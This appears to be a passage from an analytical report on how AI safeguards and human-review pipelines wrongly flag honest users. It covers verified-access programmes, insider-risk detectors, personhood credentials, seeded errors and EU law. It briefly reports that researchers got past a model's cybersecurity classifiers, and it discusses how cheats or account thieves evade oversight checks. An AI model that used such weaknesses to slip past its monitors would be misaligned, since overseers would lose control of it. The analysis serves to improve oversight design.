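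No classifier flagged the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, but it still declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5. Anthropic required users of the model to let the company keep their requests and the answers for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

The classifiers have since become stricter in one area and more lenient in another. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, so the stricter classifier may have added little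 safety in exchange for these false positives.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its restrictions. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. That figure measures the drop in blocks. It can't be converted into a false-positive rate because Anthropic did not publish how many harmless requests it tested or how many it still blocked. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained off limits.

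Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the company charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before any answer appears. The charge applies to requests involving biology, AI development and attempts to copy the model, where Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest, though it doesn't give the rates. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but an honest evaluator who submits a large set of biology questions also pays for any that are blocked this way.

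### Who gets verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosen some safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October and confirmed that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
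|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | None; the US government takes part |

Individual applicants show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic keeps members' data to monitor for misuse, with some exemptions for organisations, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations. Approved users may still find permitted work blocked. In an email that a recipient posted online, Anthropic (2026) told approved users to report suspected false positives through a form and said its team would review the specific block.

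Verification can work quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that a safeguard blocked its author's malware analysis and that Anthropic approved the author within three hours. The author thought the block was right, and guessed that having published work tied to a specific organisation had helped. A newcomer, or an auditor whose clients require secrecy, would have less of this work to show.

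OpenAI's remedy for false positives, a programme called Daybreak, requires individuals to have a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. Biometric Update reports that the check covers a government document and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed result or explain the checks behind it. The programme is not available in every region. OpenAI also removed some users' access because of a fault in its verification process, then asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

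Organisations face different obstacles. An OpenAI contract addendum removes the usual limits on a customer's liability, which might discourage a small audit firm. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits selected institutions that already have service agreements, and OpenAI concedes that the standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". In late August Anthropic was still working with the US government to set up access for life scientists, and it has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program.

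Few of these terms suit someone auditing an AI system, because they help people who use a model to test other software or to study biology. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an earlier version of the Daybreak terms, limited members to systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it would not help someone checking whether Claude gives dangerous medical advice or produces hate speech. Independent researchers cannot join the Red Team level, however skilled they are.

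### The reply that bad actors also claim to be researchers

Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and that biology makes this easy. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A company that unlocked its model for anyone who claimed to be a scientist would soon be helping people who lied about being one.

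This is a good argument against trusting what users say about themselves, but a much weaker one against verifying who they are. If 60% of the researchers among the 100 accounts can pass an identity and employment check, and 3% of the abusers can fake one, about 18 researchers and 2 abusers pass, so nine in ten verified users are genuine. But 12 researchers fail, and they are likely to be the independent ones whom the companies did not choose. Approval by universities or other outside bodies could bring in some of those 12, and critics would not have to seek permission from the companies they criticise.

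How much caution is reasonable also depends on the harm. Under Elkan's rule, if helping one abuser does 10,000 times as much damage as blocking one honest person, the company should block requests when the chance of abuse exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Blocking most professional virology may then be sensible even though nearly everyone who asks is honest. For copyright tests, if suspending a researcher does four times as much harm as letting through one more infringing picture, the threshold is 80%, so the 70% chance of abuse in the example would not justify a suspension. The reply therefore supports Anthropic's limits on biology far better than Midjourney's treatment of Southen.

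Suspensions also deter honest researchers. According to the safe harbor proposal, rules against testing discourage them from investigating weaknesses that malicious users will exploit anyway. Anthropic says it wants its own staff and safety partners to find serious flaws first. The Amazon report shows why outside testers are useful, although Amazon was one of Anthropic's partners and could raise its finding more easily than a stranger could.

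### Auditors inside an organisation

Employers face a similar problem. Insider-risk software monitors how staff use files and accounts to detect theft or snooping, and hospitals run similar checks on who opens patients' records. Auditors and system administrators read files across departments, at irregular times and often in bulk, just as an employee stealing data does.

A hypothetical company has 5,000 honest employees, including 20 auditors. On an average day the software flags 0.1% of the ordinary staff, or about five people, and half of the auditors, or ten. The overall false-positive rate is only 0.3%, but auditors receive two-thirds of the flags. Security staff may respond by questioning the auditors every day, which slows the audits, or by learning to ignore the auditors' flags. Ignoring these flags is dangerous because a thief who takes over an auditor's account gets the widest access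 in the company.

Comparing auditors with other auditors would reduce these flags. An employer, unlike an AI company looking at a stranger's account, also knows who the auditor is and can check whether she has an assignment that covers the files she opened. A flag on files outside the assignment would then be evidence of possible abuse.

Published tests of insider-risk detectors are a poor guide to how often the software wrongly flags auditors. Researchers often use a Carnegie Mellon University dataset in which both the employees and the attacks are simulated, so a low false-positive rate there may not hold for real audit work. An employer could get a better estimate from its own logs by calculating the share of auditors the software flags. Because almost all access is honest, that share is nearly the same as the false-positive rate for auditors, and the employer doesn't first have to prove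 which flags were wrong.

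## How can a pipeline protect its human reviewers and still keep bots out?

A pipeline can protect its reviewers and keep bots out if it verifies each reviewer's identity when she joins, checks the quality of her work afterwards, and gives much less weight to how she moves a mouse while working. Each measure has drawbacks and gives cheats or thieves something new to exploit. Nobody seems to have published a trial of these measures on oversight workers. The support for them comes from theory, legislation and the cases already described, so most of the numbers here are worked examples rather than findings.

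### Proving identity once

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a digital credential that shows its holder is a person and reveals nothing else about her. An issuer, such as a government, gives her at most one credential, and enrolment includes an offline step, such as checking a document in person. When a website requires proof, her device supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way of showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so the websites and the issuer cannot link her activity even if they pool their records.

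The proof suits a slow reader because it does not depend on her behaviour. It relies on AI systems being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. Adler and colleagues expected CAPTCHAs and anomaly detectors to weaken as agents learned to imitate people, and the survey agents that later passed reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's check suggest they were right.

A credential does not show that its holder did the work. The holder could paste in a chatbot's answers, let an agent use the account, or rent the credential to someone else. Adler and colleagues therefore require credentials to expire or holders to re-authenticate regularly. A labour platform could ask reviewers to re-authenticate on payday or when they sign in from a new device, so that the check never interrupts a task.

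The proposal also makes a wrongful ban harder to escape, because it is partly meant to stop banned users from returning under another name. Reid Southen could at least try to open new Midjourney accounts, but someone with a single credential could not. Having several issuers would reduce this problem, and a ban on one platform would not carry over to others because websites cannot link a person's pseudonyms. Still, a platform that adopts such credentials needs a better appeals process than it had before. It would also have to exempt auditors who test for discrimination by opening accounts under several names, since the limit of one account per person is designed to prevent people from doing so.

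Auditors usually need to prove that they are human and that they have a particular role. A role credential could carry a signed statement from an employer or university, such as "authorised to test this system until March". Adler and colleagues note that people could combine personhood credentials with other attestations, and the AI companies' verified-access programmes already do something similar for some red-teamers. It is hard to decide who should be allowed to sign, because people will sell signatures if anyone can provide them, but a company's critics won't get credentials if only that company can sign.

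### Baselines by role

A role credential lets an anomaly detector compare each person with others in the same role. Suppose ordinary employees open 20 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the software flags anyone who opens more than 50, which is three standard deviations above the average. If auditors open 60 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and their counts follow a bell curve, the software flags about 69% of their working days. If it compares auditors with other auditors instead, the same rule sets the limit at 120 files, and the software flags about one working day in 700.

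However, someone who steals an auditor's account can now take 119 files a day without a flag, when the old limit would have stopped her at 50. Checking whether the files belong to the auditor's current assignment restores much of the lost protection. A role baseline is also unreliable in small groups, and a patient insider can raise it by opening slightly more files each week.

Annotation platforms could set baselines for different ways of working as well as for different jobs. Someone who navigates by keyboard, drafts in another window or reads for long stretches could choose the matching setting without explaining why. Some cheats would choose it too, but that matters little if the setting only turns off signals that were weak evidence of cheating, such as a still mouse, and keeps every check on the work itself.

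### A person looks before anything is blocked

A pipeline can protect its reviewers by having someone examine each flagged case before the flag affects the reviewer. Until then, the reviewer keeps her access and pay, and the client holds the flagged answers out of its data. A cheat can also keep earning during this time, so cases need to be examined quickly.

If 500 reviewers each submit 40 written explanations a week and every submission goes through a detector, the pipeline runs 20,000 checks a week. Suppose 1% of the submissions are dishonest and the detector matches the rates Prolific published for its LLM check, which caught 78.9% of dishonest answers and wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest ones. The detector would then flag about 158 of the 200 dishonest submissions and 119 of the 19,800 honest ones. If a trained person needs ten minutes per flag, reviewing all 277 would take about 46 hours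 a week.

| Share dishonest | False-positive rate | Correct flags a week | Wrong flags a week | Hours to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 158 | 119 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 16 | 120 | 23 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 158 | 20 | 30 |

If the errors are independent, about one in five honest reviewers is wrongly flagged in any given week, so automatic suspension would soon remove most of the workforce. Examining the flags by hand takes 46 hours, which costs about $1,400 at $30 an hour. If the 500 reviewers each work 20 hours a week at $15 an hour, their weekly wages total $150,000, so the examinations add less than 1%.

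Understaffing is a bigger problem than the cost of reviewers. One person who can clear 30 hours of cases a week falls 16 hours further behind every week, so after a month a new flag waits about two weeks for review. Managers would then be tempted to let the software decide cases on its own.

The examiner must see the evidence, not just the software's conclusion, since many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when an investigator had been involved. On a labour platform, the examiner should judge whether the annotator's written explanation is right and shows knowledge of the task before looking at any record of pasting or tab switches. The platform can also test its examiners by adding sessions from people known to be honest to the queue and counting how many the examiners uphold.

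### Measuring who gets flagged

An operator can measure its own false-positive rate by putting people it knows to be honest through the checks. They could work in a supervised room or while someone watches on a call. They should do the real task, since a detector's error rate can change with the task. The group should include slow readers, people who draft elsewhere, users of shared networks, and people who rely on screen readers or a keyboard. It should not be limited to people with the best approval ratings, as the group in Gordon's test was.

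Breaking the results down by group can reveal that wrong flags fall disproportionately on some reviewers. If 25 of the 500 reviewers use screen readers and receive 40 of the 119 wrong flags, then 5% of the reviewers receive about a third of the wrong flags.

| Group | Honest checks | Wrong flags | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader users | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 18,800 | 79 | 0.42% |
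| Total | 19,800 | 119 | 0.6% |

The overall rate of 0.6% is accurate, but screen-reader users face a rate nearly ten times as high as everyone else's.

When testing how often a detector wrongly flags screen-reader users, recruiting more people helps more than running more checks on the same ones. If the detector flags no one in 1,000 independent honest checks, the true rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But 1,000 checks on 25 people are not independent, because each person uses the same screen reader every time. Even if none of the 25 is ever flagged, as many as 11% of screen-reader users could still have a setup that triggers the detector.

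A published false-flag rate should include the counts behind it, as in "119 wrong flags in 19,800 honest checks, on 495 people", along with the threshold, the task and how the operator established that those people were honest. "Fewer than 1% of flags overturned" is a different figure, and it falls when fewer people appeal. An operator that examines every flag by hand can also estimate the false-flag rate from ordinary work, provided the examiners judge the flags correctly. Dividing 119 by all 20,000 checks gives almost the same answer as dividing by the 19,800 honest ones.

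### Getting back in without the locked account

A reviewer can't recover her account if the process depends on something she has lost, such as the inbox of a suspended Google account. A pipeline should therefore record a second way to reach each reviewer before anything goes wrong, accept appeals from people who cannot log in, and provide a sign-in for the rating tool that does not depend on a personal email account. For an employee or an annotator who works for a contractor, a manager who knows her can confirm by phone that she is a real person.

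Thieves also target recovery channels, since persuading a support agent is often easier than guessing a password. The usual defence is to restore access in stages. At first, the reviewer can read messages, see the reason for the suspension and download her own work. Access to payments and sensitive files returns later, after a notice has gone to every contact address on record, so that the real owner has time to object if the person asking is an impostor. An honest reviewer also has to wait longer for her money, so the delay should be days, not weeks, and earnings already due should go to the bank account she registered before the lock.

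### Why paying for accuracy stops working

None of this shows the client whether the reviewers do good work. Many clients judge that by speed, but they could instead pay reviewers for correct answers. *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), by Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, showed that this gets more expensive as the AI improves, because a reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right if the AI nearly always is.

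Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the mechanism and extended the result. The AI gives a wrong answer with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e catches a wrong answer with probability q(e), so the final answer is correct with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

Her effort changes that figure only in the rare cases where the AI was wrong. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes, worth 50 cents at $15 an hour, and catches 80% of errors. If the client pays R for each correct final answer and nothing for a wrong one, checking raises her expected pay by R × p × 0.8. This exceeds 50 cents only if R is more than $0.50 / (0.8 × p).

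| How often the AI is wrong | Pay needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | $6.25 |
| 1% | $62.50 |
| 0.1% | $625 |

The client pays this on almost every task, although checking always costs the reviewer the same 50 cents. Random spot checks do not help, because a randomly chosen answer is no more likely to contain an AI error than any other. Yin and colleagues prove that bonuses for overall accuracy and for agreement with other reviewers cannot solve the problem either. Under these schemes, the pay they show to be necessary may grow more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p, but it still grows without limit as errors disappear.

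The proof covers payments that depend only on whether final answers are correct. A client could instead pay a bounty only when the reviewer fixes a wrong answer. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bounty would still have to be $625, but a diligent reviewer would earn it about once in 1,250 tasks, an average of 50 cents per task. Those tasks take about 42 hours, so she would earn one bounty a week on average and nothing in more than a third of weeks, an income few people could live on.

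According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, when vigilance costs too much, a rational firm might delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures without human checks, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

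The argument assumes that reviewers are purely self-interested, so it is a stronger warning about how a workforce's behavior will gradually change over the years than about what any one reviewer will do on a given day.

### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the client plant errors in the AI's answers on a small random share of tasks, ρ, and pay the reviewer a bonus, b, for each one she corrects. Her incentive to check then depends on ρ, which the client controls, and no longer on the AI's own error rate. If one task in 20 has a planted error, the bonus in the example needs to be $12.50, because 0.05 × 0.8 × $12.50 is 50 cents. Over 1,250 tasks, a careful reviewer would correct about 50 planted errors and earn the same $625 as under the bounty, but spread over those corrections.

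Clients can plant errors by altering a correct AI answer or by reusing real mistakes that earlier reviewers caught. Altered answers are easy to produce in bulk, but they may look different from natural mistakes. Reused mistakes are realistic, but they are in limited supply and reviewers who have seen them can tell others. Yin and colleagues argue that recognising a planted error generally requires checking the answer anyway, but this holds only while the errors vary, because reviewers who talk to each other will soon learn a repeated one. The client must also remove every planted error before anyone relies on the data, and should never let a planted request to delete a file reach a real computer.

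The scheme saved about 80% of the labelling budget in a test on survey data and about 70% in a test on protein data, for the same statistical precision. Both tests used real data but simulated the workers, assuming how they would respond to bonuses, so the results do not show how real people would behave.

Seeded errors also produce false positives if the client uses them to judge individuals. A reviewer who does 40 tasks a week sees two seeded errors a week, or 20 in ten weeks. Suppose the client flags anyone who catches 12 or fewer of the 20. A good reviewer who catches 80% in the long run has a 3% chance of being flagged, and a poor one who catches 50% has an 87% chance. With 475 good reviewers and 25 poor ones, the client would flag about 15 good reviewers and 22 poor ones, so two in five flags would be wrong. A low score should therefore lead to more seeded errors or to training before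 the client dismisses anyone. This is still a far better test than a timer for slow readers, because the extra time they take raises their scores.

Another way to keep people alert is to send them only the cases where the AI is unsure. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, and that the best policy automated those cases and left the uncertain ones to people. If the tenth of cases where the AI was least sure contained 80% of its errors, an overall error rate of 1% would become 8% in the reviewers' queue, and the pay needed per correct answer would fall from $62.50 to $7.81. The other fifth of the errors, which the AI makes confidently, would reach the public unless the client also had people check a random sample of the confident cases.

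### Second reviews and minimum times

Planted errors can test only for faults somebody has thought of. A second person can catch some of the others by reviewing a random sample of finished work without seeing the first verdict. Suppose the first reviewers found 30 faults in the sample and the second reviewers found 40, with 24 in common. The first reviewers caught 24 of the 40 faults the second reviewers found, or 60%. If they caught the same share of all the faults, there were about 50 in total, and both groups missed about four. The true total is probably higher, because some faults are hard for anyone to see.

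A third person should settle disagreements by looking at the evidence, because a vote would again penalize reviewers for noticing what others miss. Re-reviewing a tenth of the work adds about 10% to the wage bill. Reviewers who know each other may copy verdicts or judge friends leniently, so the assignment has to be random and anonymous.

Second reviews also help the client measure how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* describes an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they see only some of the outcomes. Checking a random sample, whether or not the first reviewer agreed with the AI, gives an estimate without that selection bias.

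Time is still useful as a lower limit. If a task takes about four minutes just to read, the client could ask for an explanation when someone finishes in under two. Fast readers and people who have already seen the text will sometimes finish too quickly, so the client has reason to ask before rejecting their work. Cheats can get around the limit by waiting. To guard against padded hours, the client can ask for a short note on tasks that take several times the median. A reviewer who spent an hour on a chemotherapy answer can list the sources she read, which will often be useful to the client.

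### What European law requires

Several European laws deal with automated suspension or human oversight, but each covers different people, and one will not apply for another year.

The law that fits annotators most closely is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers paid work that individuals do in the EU through a digital platform that uses automated monitoring or decision-making, wherever the platform is based and whether or not the worker is an employee. An annotator in Paris who works through a platform like Outlier would probably qualify, but an annotator in Nairobi, an unpaid red-teamer or an auditor on an AI company's own staff would not. Workers hired through a subcontractor get the same protection as those with a direct contract.

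Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Staff who oversee automated decisions need the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Under Article 11, the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day a suspension or refusal of payment takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her, and change the system if necessary.

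These rules affect several of the remedies. Platforms must tell workers which main parameters their systems use and how much each one counts, so they could hardly keep the whole list of signals secret, though they might withhold exact thresholds. They must not process personal data to infer a disability, so a study of false positives among screen-reader users should rely on volunteers who disclose that they use one. They also must not identify a worker by matching her biometric data against a database of other people's. Comparing her selfie with her own identity card still seems to be allowed, but searching a database of typing rhythms to identify who is typing might not be.

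The directive places its duties on platforms, but on Prolific the client, rather than the platform, often rejects an answer after seeing a low authenticity rating. It is unclear whether such a rejection counts as the platform's decision.

National governments had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Platform Work Directive into law, and most missed the deadline. The day before it, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries that had done so. Two days after it, Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reported four: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations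 to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Until the other 23 countries pass their laws, workers there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform. DLA Piper's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* describes one example of the coming laws, a Czech bill that would ban automated termination and provide for a designated person with authority to override the software.

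Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers more people. It gives individuals a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The regulation protects people in the EU whose behaviour a company monitors, paid or not, and people elsewhere whose data an EU-based company processes. The annotator in Nairobi might therefore qualify if her contractor were in Dublin.

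Losing an account that provides most of someone's income would probably count as a significant effect, but losing the pay for one small task might not. A platform can also try to argue that a decision wasn't "solely" automated because an employee clicked "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that computing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it in deciding how to treat someone. The same reasoning might apply to a bot score that a client follows without further checks.

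Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms that publish their content at least six months to complain, free of charge, after a platform removes their posts or suspends their account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The rule has applied to most platforms since February 2024, with an exemption for small companies. A European researcher whom Facebook suspended for something she posted could use it, but an annotator locked out of a private rating tool could not, because the tool does not publish anything.

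Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, resisting the habit of trusting it, and overriding or stopping it. This benefits people who supervise systems in areas such as hiring and credit, not those who rate chatbot answers for training. However, the high-risk list also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so an annotator could benefit if an anomaly detector rates her performance, because somebody would have to be able to overrule the detector. But a formula that only divides active seconds by 600 is probably too simple to count as AI.

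This article was due to apply from August 2026, but a regulation the European Union adopted in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Luxembourg's business federation, FEDIL, includes human oversight among the postponed duties. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A vendor that sells a worker-monitoring system before December 2027 therefore has a reason to avoid significant design changes afterwards.

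| Law | Which reviewers | Main protection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Paid platform workers in the EU | A human decides suspensions; written reasons; review within two weeks | National law in four countries |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People in the EU, and some who work for EU-based companies | Limits on fully automated decisions; human intervention | In force |
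| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users of platforms that publish content | Free complaint, not decided by software alone | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee high-risk AI, and workers whom such AI evaluates | Systems that people can understand and override | From December 2027 |

Most of the raters who described time targets and unpaid suspensions work in the United States, where these laws rarely reach them.

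### Trusted accounts and careless staff

Security staff reasonably object that if verified reviewers are exempt from the usual checks, their accounts become the ones most worth stealing, and careless employees can use the exemption to avoid scrutiny. An attacker who needs to look normal would rather buy one trusted account than create many new ones.

The objection rules out exempting people from every check, but a reviewer only needs the pipeline to stop counting slowness, a still mouse or an open reference tab against her. It can still check whether her device is new, whether the files match her assignment and whether her answers are right. A thief who takes over her account will fail the device check if he uses his own computer, and will probably fail the answer check if he knows nothing about the subject. Short expiry dates and a fresh login before any large download limit what he can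 do in the meantime.

Careless staff gain little protection either, because the behavioural checks were never good at finding them. Someone who moves the mouse constantly and approves everything looks human and productive. Seeded errors would expose her within a few months, as long as every reviewer receives them, including the most trusted.

A reviewer's latitude should depend on what the account can do. By Elkan's rule, a rating account that could only add a few bad labels if stolen warrants far less suspicion than a red-team account that could unlock dangerous capabilities. For such red-team accounts, daily re-authentication and a second person's approval are reasonable, even though nearly everyone they delay is honest. Neither these measures nor mouse tracking would stop an insider who passes every seeded-error check and steals only files her assignment covers.
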